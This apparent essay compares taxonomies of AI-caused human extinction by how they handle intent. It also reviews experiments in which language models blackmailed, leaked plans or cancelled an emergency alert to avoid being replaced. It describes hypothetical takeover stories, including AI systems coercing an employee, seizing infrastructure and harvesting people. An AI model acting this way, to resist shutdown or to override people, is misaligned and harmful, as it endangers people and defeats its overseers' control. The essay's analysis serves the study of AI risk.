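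It can also be unclear who the creators are. The company that made the delivery drone wanted to deliver parcels, so an attack with it is criminal weaponization only if the criminal who altered the drone counts as the creator of a new technology. That seems reasonable, but Critch and Russell also give the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as an example of a bigger-than-expected impact. A terrorist who simply asks a chatbot for help has created no AI technology, so the questions, read literally, are about the chatbot's developers, and the terrorist's intentions don't affect the classification.

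Two of their stories show that even the first question can be hard to answer. In one, scientists publish an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants and police use it to choose suspects. As a result, people who resemble past offenders lose work, some of them steal, and the predictions come true. In the other, the makers of a chatbot that gives personal advice release it as open source. More than half of people in their twenties use it, and groups of friends leave their jobs together because it keeps telling them to get away from whatever causes them stress. In both stories, one team made the software and the public spread it, yet Critch and Russell put the arrest algorithm under diffusion of responsibility and the chatbot under "bigger than expected".

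This may be because employers and police share the blame for what the arrest algorithm does. The description of Type 1 refers to accountability for a technology's "creation or use", but the question that leads to it refers only to creation.

When Critch announced his paper with Russell, he hoped it would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. Their tree is exhaustive largely because of Type 1, which they describe as a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything. The drawback is that Type 1 can contain disasters that have little in common except that they fit nowhere else.

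### Who meant to kill

Critch and Jacob Tsimerman sort omnicides into five classes and illustrate each with a story. One class covers omnicides with no intent to kill behind them. The other four cover intended omnicides, divided by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system.

In the unintentional omnicide scenario, robots outvote people and solar panels pay better than crops. Farming ends, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse in some regions. The machines kill some people who protest violently, and most of the others starve.

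In the story about states, automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they have less to lose from a war. Partly to look tough in negotiations, governments programme huge fleets of drones to retaliate whenever someone crosses a red line. Each retaliation crosses another line, and the drones keep fighting as the people they were meant to defend die out.

The story for institutions is about robotics companies that can mine, manufacture and handle their own defence without outside help, and whose employees become more loyal to them than to their countries. One company attacks a foreign country without authorisation, which leads to fighting with its own government and then between companies and governments around the world. Another company releases a lethal pathogen and tries to bargain with its private vaccine, but the negotiations fail and most people die.

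The individuals are terrorists. Cheap simulations of the world become popular, and people compete to commit the most shocking atrocities in them. Some come to want human extinction in reality. Several groups practise a worldwide attack in simulation until they have solved every problem, then carry it out.

In the last story, the social media system that fears being switched off bribes and intimidates an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI system. Together the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A world war follows between people who accept their rule and people who don't. The systems keep the survivors entertained until machines can run the economy alone, then harvest all organic life, including humans, for building materials and fuel.

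Critch and Tsimerman note that Critch and Russell's earlier taxonomy doesn't explicitly consider omnicide. They also say the taxonomy doesn't include whether humans are involved, or how many, as a variable. That is only partly right. Critch and Russell don't count the people involved, but their first question separates disasters with one accountable group from disasters with many unconnected creators.

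### The first class that fits

When a disaster fits more than one class, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first that fits, in the order of the stories above. This rule matters only for the four kinds of intentional omnicide, because an unintentional omnicide involves no intent to kill. Suppose a government orders an AI system to destroy an enemy, and the system kills everyone else too because they might switch it off. The government and the system both intended to kill, but states come before AI systems in the list, so this is an omnicide by a state. If the list were reversed, the same event would be an omnicide by AI.

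Because of this order, an AI system's intent decides the class only if no state, institution or individual intended to kill.

Exclusive classes have the advantage that their probabilities can be added. Critch does this with a different pair of classes in a discussion of his 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. His personal forecast is a 35 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct because it loses control of one of the first very capable AI systems, and a further 50 per cent chance that it goes extinct through the gradual takeover of the economy by machines, for a total of 85 per cent.

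A reader asked how the gradual process could be the cause of extinction, since technology capable of the first disaster would probably kill everyone sooner. Critch replied that if people lose control of an AI system and it then builds an economy that kills them, he counts this as loss of control, because nobody could have prevented the extinction once control was lost. By that rule, the two systems' takeover determines how the last story is classified, whatever they intend when they harvest people.

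### Transferred intent

Critch and Tsimerman borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law to decide what counts as intentional. If a gunman aims at one person, misses and kills a bystander, the law treats this as murder even though he did not want to kill the bystander.

Critch and Tsimerman apply the doctrine on a much larger scale, counting the whole omnicide as intentional if someone means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result. Without this rule, the omnicides in the stories about states and institutions would be hard to call intentional, because the governments wanted to defeat their enemies and the company with the pathogen wanted to negotiate.

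The rule also changes the classification of the case in which a man wanted to kill a business rival. The extinction is an intentional omnicide by an individual in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, because he intended to kill one person, but an unexpectedly large impact in Critch and Russell's.

However, they don't apply it consistently. They describe omnicide by AI as a class in which no human intends omnicide, but the other intentional classes require only an intent to kill some people. People on both sides of the war in the last story presumably meant to kill their opponents, which would meet that standard. A large share of humanity died, and the winners ended up under the rule of machines that later exterminated them. If the extermination resulted from the war, the story should arguably be in one of the human classes, which come first.

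### The reference cases in both trees

| Case | Critch and Russell | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|
| A: the system kills people who could stop it | Bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference | Intentional, by AI |
| B: the system takes farmland and people starve | Bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference | Unintentional |
| B with saboteurs: the system takes farmland so that saboteurs starve | Bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference | Intentional, by AI |
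| C: automated firms outbid people for land and food | Diffusion of responsibility | Unintentional |

In case A, the laboratory is a unified group that doesn't want to harm anyone, so three types remain. If it thought it was building a minor research tool, the type is "bigger than expected". If it hoped to transform medicine and saw no serious danger, the type is "worse than expected". If it saw the danger and went ahead, the type is "willful indifference". The same three types apply to whoever built the system in case B.

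Critch and Russell have no class for an AI system that itself means to kill. In discussing impacts that are worse than expected, they mention that a system might have an incentive to stop its user from turning it off, and might do so by deceiving the user or making the user dependent on it. But they treat this as an example of how a well-meant product can go wrong, and the system's incentive doesn't affect how they classify the case. Two identical systems could kill everyone for the same reason and still belong to different classes, because one developer foresaw the risk and the other did not.

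This choice may be sensible if the aim is accountability, since a fine can punish a company or change its behaviour, and it is unclear what would count as holding an AI system to account. It also makes the questions easier to answer, because an investigator could look for a developer's expectations in its emails, plans and risk assessments. The system's own reasons, which separate the original case B from the version with saboteurs, are harder to establish.

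On the other hand, an engineer would want to know whether the system has a reason to resist correction from the start, and a taxonomy that doesn't distinguish case A from case B leaves this out.

The taxonomies also disagree about wars between automated armies. Critch and Tsimerman classify the war between drone fleets as intentional omnicide by states. In Critch and Russell's taxonomy it is arguably a diffusion of responsibility, like the flash crash, although state weaponization seems the obvious equivalent and their description of that category mentions war. Each country built its own fleet, and the disaster came from the way the fleets reacted to one another. No single military is primarily accountable for that, so the answer to the first question is arguably no, even though every government involved had built machines to kill people.

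### Harvested people and dead protesters

Case B is unintentional omnicide by Critch and Tsimerman's definition, but their stories cast some doubt on this. Their story of intentional killing by AI ends with a machine using people's bodies as raw material, which is the standard example of indifference, as in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms.

Transferred intent doesn't seem to justify this. The two AI systems probably intended some deaths during the war, but the harvest begins much later, when the survivors are docile and threaten no one. A gunman who misses his target and hits a bystander causes both the danger and the death with one shot, but the systems decide separately, and for a different reason, to harvest people.

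A better defence is that harvesting people is too close to killing them to count as a separate aim. This defence faces the problem of closeness, but the harvest also belongs with case A rather than case B under Quinn's test.

The number of decision-makers may be a simpler explanation. In the story of unintentional omnicide, the machine economy has a great many members, whereas in the story of intentional omnicide by AI, two AI systems rule the world. People may find it more natural to attribute an intention to two rulers than to an economy, whether or not the rulers want anyone dead. If that is why the harvest seems intentional, the classification depends partly on how many decision-makers there are, even though the official question is only about intent. Case B, with one indifferent system, would then be difficult to place.

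The unintentional story has the opposite problem. Critch and Tsimerman say that nobody in it has a goal of killing humans, but its machines kill violent protesters "as pests", and people generally kill pests on purpose. Under the rule about transferred intent, the story's classification depends on whether everyone else died as a result of those killings.

The farms were already closing when the protests began, so most people might have starved anyway. In that case, the killings were a small deliberate crime during an unintended famine, and the story is classified correctly. But some of the protesters were trying to regain control of the political system. If they could have succeeded and reopened the farms, killing them helped cause everyone's death. The story would then be an intentional omnicide by AI, because robots did the killing and no human institution wanted it. The text supports either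 reading, though the protesters seem unlikely to have succeeded because the machines greatly outnumbered them.

### Owners who accept extinction

Critch and Russell use the production web as an example of diffusion of responsibility (Type 1). Critch later described people who accept replacement by machines, and many of them seem to fit willful indifference (Type 4), since they allow a harm they foresee for the sake of profit or some other goal. It is therefore unclear whether the production web should move from Type 1 to Type 4.

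The classification depends more on how organised these people are than on what they know. Critch and Russell count a social movement as a unified group, so if a movement of people who accepted replacement had created most of the automated firms' technology, the answer to the first question would be yes. Its members would expect a major impact and a substantial risk. If they didn't want to harm anyone, the production web would be a case of willful indifference. If they wanted to punish humanity, it would be a case of criminal weaponization.

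But Critch describes a looser alliance, whose members have very different motives. They can work together without telling one another their reasons, and they would probably co-own companies with many people who want humanity to survive. Such an alliance seems unlikely to be primarily accountable for the technology. The production web would then still count as a diffusion of responsibility, no matter how many people knew how it would end.

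Knowledge therefore affects the classification only if the people who have it form a group. A famine caused by a thousand separate firms is Type 1 whether none of them foresaw it or each had an accurate forecast and ignored it. "Diffusion of responsibility" is a generous description of the second case, since each firm would be willfully indifferent if it had acted alone. Critch and Russell's scheme could deal with this if someone asked its later questions about each participant in a Type 1 disaster as well as about unified groups.

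People can also expect extinction without being willing to cause it. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said some AI researchers had told him that humanity would of course go extinct, and that their field's job was to make the machines that would replace humans. He called this attitude defeatist. A researcher who thinks extinction is inevitable may believe that his work makes no difference. That belief might be wrong, but it is not quite the same as deciding that the work is worth the extinction.

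Critch and Tsimerman don't classify an omnicide as intentional just because people accept it. In their unintentional story, many people accept the process as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. The production web would move to another class only if someone intended to kill, and some of its owners might. A wish to punish humanity, or to make way for AI, appears both in Critch's essay and among the terrorists' motives in the story about individuals. A terrorist with this wish releases a weapon, while an investor might only buy shares in a mining company and vote against regulation.

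It is unclear how much such an investor must contribute for the omnicide to count as intentional. If a few shareholders out of millions hope that everyone dies, but the famine would happen without them, it would be odd to call the famine an intentional omnicide by individuals. But if they use their votes to block the one law that would have saved the farmland, that description seems fair.

### Extinction without killing

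Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling births, and apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. They say, correctly, that human survival logically requires preventing all five of their pathways, but preventing those five would not be sufficient.

They are probably right that the danger is less urgent. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and it would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, for eight billion people to dwindle to one. Even if births stopped tomorrow, the youngest people could live for another century, which would leave time to notice the problem and try to solve it.

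Still, the route is close to the ones they do describe. In their last story, the AI systems make the survivors' lives pleasant, and many people fall in love with machines designed to placate them. If those people had no children, the systems could wait for them to die out. Nobody would kill anyone, so the extinction would fall outside the taxonomy, even if the systems had planned it from the start.

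Critch and Russell could include extinction caused by people no longer having children, because they start from harm rather than killing. Suppose a company sells artificial companions as a niche product, and they are so appealing that people stop having children. The impact is bigger than the company expected. But everyone involved might have lived a long and happy life, so anyone classifying the case would first have to decide whether the extinction had harmed anybody.

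## Where do other taxonomies of AI risk put them?

Critch's two taxonomies sort AI disasters mainly by intent. Most others sort them by what went wrong, such as a crime, a design error or a race between companies, and use intent mainly to identify the crimes. None of the seven schemes below has a separate class for an AI system that intends to kill, although one has codes that can record such intent.

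### How the system became dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asks how and when an AI system became dangerous. The answer to "when" is either before or after deployment. For "how", he lists four causes, which makes eight classes in all:

- On purpose: someone builds the system to do harm or corrupts it later. A hacker might change a plus to a minus in the objective of a system that is meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to maximise the number of cases.
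- By mistake: the system has bugs or badly chosen goals, or it misunderstands a command.
- Environment: the danger comes from the system's surroundings. A cosmic ray might flip the one bit that keeps the system friendly, or people might run a program they found in an alien radio signal.
- Independently: the system modifies itself, perhaps improving itself until it pursues its own goals.

In Yampolskiy's taxonomy, "on purpose" always refers to a person's purpose. He lists AI that kills people to protect itself, which is almost exactly case A, among mistakes that show up after deployment. The same class includes a system that builds "excessive infrastructure for trivial goals", which is close to case B.

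Yampolskiy puts each case in more than one category, though. He classes a system that resists being switched off because its designers failed to make it cooperative as a mistake from before deployment. He classes a self-improving system whose demand for resources harms all life on Earth as dangerous "independently". The column for Case B therefore depends on whether the system's demand for electricity came from a design error or from its own improvements. Yampolskiy says most problems fit several categories and that he put each where it was most likely to occur.

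Case C does not fit well anywhere in Yampolskiy's taxonomy. The closest match is his remark, under independent causes after deployment, that groups of collaborating AI systems may be dangerous even if every member is safe. But the firms in case C compete, and their software need not have modified itself. Yampolskiy also classes artificial accountants that bring down the economy as a mistake, and describes technological unemployment as a mild danger.

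Critch and Russell criticize him for presuming that the creators of a system share one intention. This seems fair for the first two columns, but it doesn't apply to the other two, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit whatever the creators wanted. The more general problem for case C is that nearly all the classes describe how one system goes wrong, but case C can happen without any single system going wrong.

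Yampolskiy gives human purpose such a prominent place because he thinks deliberately malevolent AI is the most important problem in the field, since someone who wants to do harm can build in every other kind of flaw as well. He also points out that sceptics often dismiss dangerous side effects because they may never appear in real systems, but can't dismiss deliberately designed harm on those grounds. He thinks the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel is probably the least likely route to dangerous AI.

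Hendrycks and colleagues instead classify disasters by their proximate cause, the one closest to the harm. They name four sources of risk and match each to a type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These types are close to Yampolskiy's four columns. The biggest difference is that "environment" now means the pressure that competing companies and armies put on one another, rather than cosmic rays and alien signals.

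That change gives case C a class. In an AI race, competition can push people to hand decisions to machines little by little, until people have lost their power. Cases A and B belong under rogue AIs, which take harmful actions "without regard for human wellbeing". An AI can go rogue through proxy gaming, in which it pursues a measure of success instead of what the measure was supposed to track, as the email software did when it made its users nervous. It can also go rogue through goal drift, in which its goals change over time.

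The word "proximate" matters when an event has several causes. Suppose the laboratory in case A was racing a rival, and a manager skipped a safety test to save a week. The race, the careless organisation and the rogue system all contributed to the killing, but the event is classified under rogue AI because the system's decision came last.

### Accidents and malfunctions

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes a simpler, common division into accident risks, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse risks, where someone uses a system for a malicious purpose. Cases A and B are both accidents by this definition. "Accident" is a poor description of case A if we consider the system, which planned the killings and carried them out, but it makes more sense from the point of view of the laboratory, which did not want anyone killed.

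"Accident" can also suggest that nobody is to blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post to mean that much, perhaps most, of the risk comes from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, doesn't think "accident" rules out blame when it is about a product, since people call the failures of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

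However people understand the term, a laboratory that took every known precaution and one that ignored its own staff's warnings would both be classed as having had an accident.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI systems that can do many kinds of task, has three classes:

- Malicious use includes criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
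- Malfunctions include problems with reliability and loss of control.
- Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Cases A and B would both be malfunctions. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defines loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which one or more systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to regain it. Both cases meet this definition. A system that outwits and kills all of humanity is therefore in the same broad class as one that is merely unreliable. "Malfunction" is accurate in that the system doesn't do what people built it for, but a system like the one in case A would be working extremely well by its own standards.

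The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses the same three classes as both later editions and is the clearest about whose intent matters. It says malfunctions can cause serious risks "even when users have no intention to cause harm". The 2025 edition says only that malfunctions cause "unintended harm". The harm in case A would hardly be unintended if the system's own aims counted.

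### Harm without a culprit

Neither misuse nor accident describes case C well. Nobody uses the software maliciously, and it does what its owners asked.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noticed this gap in areas such as nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict, where AI could be destabilising even without misuse or a system failure. Suppose AI made one country's missiles easier for its enemies to find. In a crisis, its government might launch them early for fear of losing them.

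Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a third perspective, which they call structural and which focuses on the situation people are in rather than on what one person or system does. They ask, for example, whether a technology creates new conflicts between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition more like a winner-take-all contest. Case C is a conflict between private gain and public harm, since each purchase of land benefits a firm at the expense of people who need food.

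Structural risks are hard to separate from other kinds because almost every disaster has structural causes somewhere in its history. The laboratory that skipped a safety test because of a rival had an accident, but competition was one of the causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the boundaries would then be vague. One could also ask whether a disaster came mostly from malice, incompetence or incentives. That question can be answered for case C as stipulated, where incentives are nearly the whole cause. It would be harder to answer for a famine in which some owners were greedy, some were careless and a few had welcomed the prospect of human extinction.

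The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would probably class case C as a systemic risk, but the case doesn't quite match either heading in that class. Unemployment and the loss of autonomy may explain why people can't outbid the machine firms or stop them, but people die because they have no food. The interim report mentioned environmental effects as an example of systemic risk, which would have been a closer match, but the 2026 edition's chapter on risks no longer gives them a separate heading.

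Case C could also count as a loss of control. The 2025 definition refers to "one or more" systems, and nobody may be able to stop thousands of automated firms once people depend on them. But each owner can still give orders to their own software. Whether anyone controls the economy as a whole depends largely on whether governments can still regulate it, which the case doesn't specify.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies catastrophes by how they unfold rather than by who is responsible. It distinguishes decisive risks, which involve a sudden, overwhelming event, from accumulative risks, which build up from many smaller harms. Case A is decisive if the virus spreads quickly, and case C is accumulative. Case B could be either, because it has a single cause, but the famine may take years and there may be no moment at which it becomes irreversible.

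This distinction doesn't depend on intent. If an AI system set out to kill everyone through a long series of small, seemingly unrelated disruptions, the risk would arguably still be accumulative.

### What the system knows

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

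Misuse is harm that a user asks for. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing the behaviour of any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm.

Case A is misalignment, because the system must know that the laboratory doesn't want its staff dead. Case C is a structural risk, because if one firm held back, another would buy the land.

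Case B has to be divided according to what the system knows. If the system foresees the famine and knows that its developer would object, the famine is a result of misalignment. If it never considers the effect on food, the same famine is a mistake. This is similar to the difference in criminal law between killing knowingly and killing negligently. Unlike the division between misuse and accident, this test takes the system's state of mind into account, but it doesn't distinguish a system that needs people dead from one that knows they will die and doesn't care.

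A completely ignorant version of case B may be unlikely, because a system able to take over the world's farmland against people's resistance would have to know a lot about people, including that they need food. Such ignorance is easier to imagine if the system uses one of the learning algorithms Ashton mentions, which don't explicitly predict results. An investigator might then have to classify human extinction as a mistake.

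This matters for the rest of the paper, which concentrates on technical ways to deal with misuse and misalignment. For misalignment, it proposes training the model to be aligned, and using monitoring and access control to limit the damage in case the training fails. Case A and the knowing version of case B are therefore among its main subjects, while case C and the ignorant version of case B fall in the two classes it doesn't focus on.

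### How one database codes intent

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, have collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, including Yampolskiy's paper, the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Critch and Russell's taxonomy. The repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain, also sorts the risks by topic. To describe what causes a risk, coders answer three questions about it:

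- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause it? "Other" covers interactions between the two and entries that don't make this clear.
- Intent: was the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)? "Other" covers entries that don't specify.
- Timing: does the risk occur before deployment or after it? "Other" covers both stages and entries that don't give a time.

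Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's scheme and revised it as they tried it out. They first translated "independently" as an unintentional cause inside the AI system. Coders then found the category "cause" too broad, so the team replaced it with one for who or what acts. An AI system can now be the entity behind an intentional harm, a combination Yampolskiy had no class for.

Case A would be an intentional harm by an AI system after deployment. Case B would be too, if the system expected the famine, because the definition of "intentional" refers to what the entity expected rather than what it wanted. The definition resembles oblique intent in English law in this respect. In case C, both people and software make the decisions, and their expectations aren't specified, so the coders would probably choose "other" for both entity and intent.

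The team was able to code 1,480 of the risks in this way. The shares in the March 2026 version are:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: 38% | AI: 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional: 35% | Unintentional: 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

Intentional and unintentional harms are equally common among the coded risks. Humans cause about two thirds of the intentional harms, and AI systems cause most of the unintentional ones. Intentional harm by humans makes up about 23 per cent of all the coded risks, and intentional harm by AI systems makes up 8 to 10 per cent.

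The results also differ a great deal by topic. This table shows the answers about intent for several topics that bear on the reference cases, with unfair discrimination for comparison. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Topic | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 85% | 3% | 13% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 70% | 14% | 16% |
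| AI pursuing its own goals | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Power centralization | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Multi-agent risks | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Unfair discrimination | 2% | 78% | 20% |

Slattery and colleagues use power centralization as an example of how often authors leave intent ambiguous or don't mention it. The figures only partly support this, because the 35 per cent and the 33 per cent are entries in which the intent was clear enough to code, though in opposite directions. Power can become concentrated because a government sets out to control its citizens, or because only a few companies can afford the computers. Authors who describe these two routes may both be clear about intent, and may not disagree.

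Only the 31 per cent coded "other" could show a lack of clarity, and even this figure is hard to interpret. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes "other" as covering risks presented "without clearly specifying the intentionality". But the coders also use it for harms that can happen with or without intent, such as a system that infringes people's privacy. An author who explains that power can become concentrated both by design and by accident would therefore get the same code as one who said nothing about intent. An early version of the scheme had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but the team merged them for simplicity.

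Authors can disagree about a risk even when few entries fall under "other". Only 15 per cent of the entries for competitive dynamics do, but the rest split almost evenly between intentional and unintentional. For the loss of human agency and autonomy, the share of "other" is 48 per cent.

There are further reasons for caution:

- The percentages leave out 136 risks that didn't come with enough information to assess their causes. Counting all of these as "other" would raise its overall share for intent from 30 to about 36 per cent.
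- Power centralization accounts for about 4 per cent of the risks with a topic, or roughly 60 entries, so the difference between 35 and 33 per cent is about one entry.
- A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.
- Some research groups appear several times. Three of the 74 documents, for example, are by Weidinger and colleagues and have overlapping classifications.

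The 52 per cent figure for AI pursuing its own goals doesn't show that many authors expect AI to be hostile, because "intentional" covers any outcome the system expected. A system that foresees that its solar panels will cause a famine and builds them anyway gets the same code as one that releases a virus.

Case C is hard to find in the database. Only five of the 74 documents contain a risk that the coders classed as multi-agent, meaning that it arises from interactions between AI systems. Critch and Russell's taxonomy is not among them, although it includes the production web. The coders assigned each risk only its most relevant topic, and put Critch and Russell's risks under weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. Someone looking for economies of interacting machines under "multi-agent risks" would therefore miss the production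 web, one of the most detailed descriptions of such an economy.

### Whose intent counts

Unlike Critch and Russell's taxonomy, most of these schemes don't have a fixed order of questions, so the second column of this table gives the main question each one is based on.

| Scheme | Main question | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | How and when did the system become dangerous? | By mistake | By mistake or independently | Independently, but a poor fit |
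| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Was it misuse, an accident or the effect of a structure? | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | What was the proximate cause? | Rogue AI | Rogue AI | AI race |
| Kasirzadeh | Is the catastrophe sudden or gradual? | Decisive | Either | Accumulative |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Did a user want the harm, or did the system know about it? | Misalignment | Misalignment if the system foresees the famine, otherwise a mistake | Structural risk |
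| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Was it malicious use, a malfunction or a wider effect on society? | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk, or perhaps a malfunction |
| Slattery and colleagues | Who or what caused it, and did they expect it? | AI, intentional | AI, intentional if the system expects the famine, otherwise unintentional | Probably "other" for both |

Three of the schemes in the table have a class for people who mean to do harm, and put hostile and indifferent AI (cases A and B) together in another class. These are the schemes of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hendrycks and colleagues define the class containing A and B by the system's own behaviour towards people, while the other two treat both cases as accidents or malfunctions.

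Yampolskiy also uses "on purpose" only for people, but he has no single class for misaligned systems, so cases A and B can fall in different classes. Google DeepMind's paper has a class called misalignment, and whether a case belongs in it depends partly on what the AI system knows. Slattery and colleagues accept that an AI system can have intentions of its own. Kasirzadeh's distinction doesn't involve intent.

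Critch and Tsimerman separate case A from case B by what the system is trying to achieve, but none of these seven taxonomies does. Those that separate the two cases do so by what the system foresees, how it became dangerous or how quickly people die.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping them together. In the version of case B with saboteurs, the system has the same goal and gives people the same weight as in the original. It intends their deaths only because living people would cut its cables. Whether such a system kills on purpose depends on its circumstances, so knowing whether it intended the killing may be little help in working out what is wrong with it.

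The argument doesn't work for a system that hates people, since it would want to harm them even if they posed no threat. How to classify such a system depends mostly on how it came to hate them. If a terrorist trained it to, most of these schemes would put it under human malice. If the hatred was an accidental result of careless training, Hendrycks and colleagues would class the system as a rogue AI, along with the one that wanted only electricity.

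## What do experiments, incidents and expert surveys show so far?

The reference cases specify motives, but in real events investigators have to infer what a system was aiming at from its behaviour and its written reasoning. The best evidence comes from simulated offices and from two incidents in the summer of 2026. It involves no deaths, and it bears mostly on case A and hardly at all on case C.

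### Would a model let someone die to avoid replacement?

In June 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", an experiment on 16 language models from several companies. Each model handled the email of a fictional company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry, and could send messages and carry out commands. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes three scenarios:

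- Blackmail: the emails reveal that an executive called Kyle plans to shut the model down and replace it, and that he is having an affair.
- Espionage: the company's new direction conflicts with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asks for confidential plans. Nobody threatens to replace the model, and the researchers made clear that a leak would not improve its position.
- Emergency alert: Kyle is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen. The model can cancel the automatic call for help.

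Salib reports how often the models chose the harmful action:

| Scenario | Lowest rates | Highest rates | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (five models from five companies) | 79% | 96% | Claude Opus 4: 96% |
| Espionage (all 16 models) | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 4%; GPT-4o: 6% | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Gemini models: 99% or 100% | Every model leaked at least once |
| Emergency alert | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 0% | DeepSeek-R1: 94% | Average: about 60%; Claude Opus 4: 65% |

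None of the reasoning that Salib quotes expresses dislike of Kyle. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert was "severe" but guaranteed that he could not carry out the shutdown. GPT-4.5 weighed the risk of behaving unethically against the threat to its existence, then drafted the blackmail email. In some versions, the replacement had the same goals as the model, so a shutdown should not have mattered to a model that cared only about those goals. Claude Opus 4 still resisted, saying it could not verify that the goals were the same.

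Salib admits that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The control versions of the experiment avoid this problem. Without the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in one sample out of a hundred.

This comes close to the behavioural test for intention, which makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. If nobody plans to replace a model, it is already certain to keep running, and the blackmail stops. That suggests the blackmailing models were aiming to keep running. The equivalent test for Kyle's death would make it certain that the rescuers arrive too late. A model that wanted him dead would then have no reason to cancel the alert. Salib doesn't mention such a test, but DeepSeek-R1's explanation suggests that it would not have cancelled the alert in that case. If so, the scenario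 is a small-scale example of case A.

The espionage scenario is more like case B. The model leaks the plans because a competitor could use them to advance the model's goal, and the employer's loss doesn't help with that. The scenario also shows that a model can harm people even when nothing threatens it.

### How well do the results hold up?

Anthropic called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would set up current models in this way, according to Fortune (2025). The other scenarios were contrived too. In some versions of the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib thinks many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. The rates therefore apply to situations where harming someone is almost the only alternative to accepting replacement, and can't be used to predict how often a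 model in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone.

The models may also have realised that the story was fictional. When the researchers asked them to consider this before acting, the models misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected a test. Salib concludes that models may behave worse in real life than in experiments. That may be right, but the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so whatever led a model to take the story seriously in a particular run may also have led it to play the villain the story seemed to call for.

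A small replication had a very different result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models, 48 times in total. Every model clearly refused to leak the documents. Some answers about blackmail hit the length limit before the model had decided, but their reasoning was heading towards refusal.

But each model attempted each scenario only six times. A model that blackmails people a third of the time would still have a 9 per cent chance of refusing all six times. The scenarios were also a year old and widely known by then, so newer models could have learned about them in training. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios.

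*AM-Bench* (2026) tests ten models on 35 new scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62 per cent of the time on average and 85 per cent in its worst condition. Grok 4.20 averaged 36 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 33 per cent. The GPT models had moderately low rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever misbehaved in any condition. As in Anthropic's controls, rates were near zero when the models had neither a threat to respond to nor an opportunity to do harm.

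The wide range matters for the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to remove people who could stop it. If that reason always decided what a system did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have acted on it too. Its training may have given it enough regard for people to outweigh the reason, or may have taught it to recognise tests. A low score is compatible with both explanations, which have very different implications for a system that could kill everyone.

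### Hostility from narrow training

Another line of research has produced statements closer to hatred. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The trained model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

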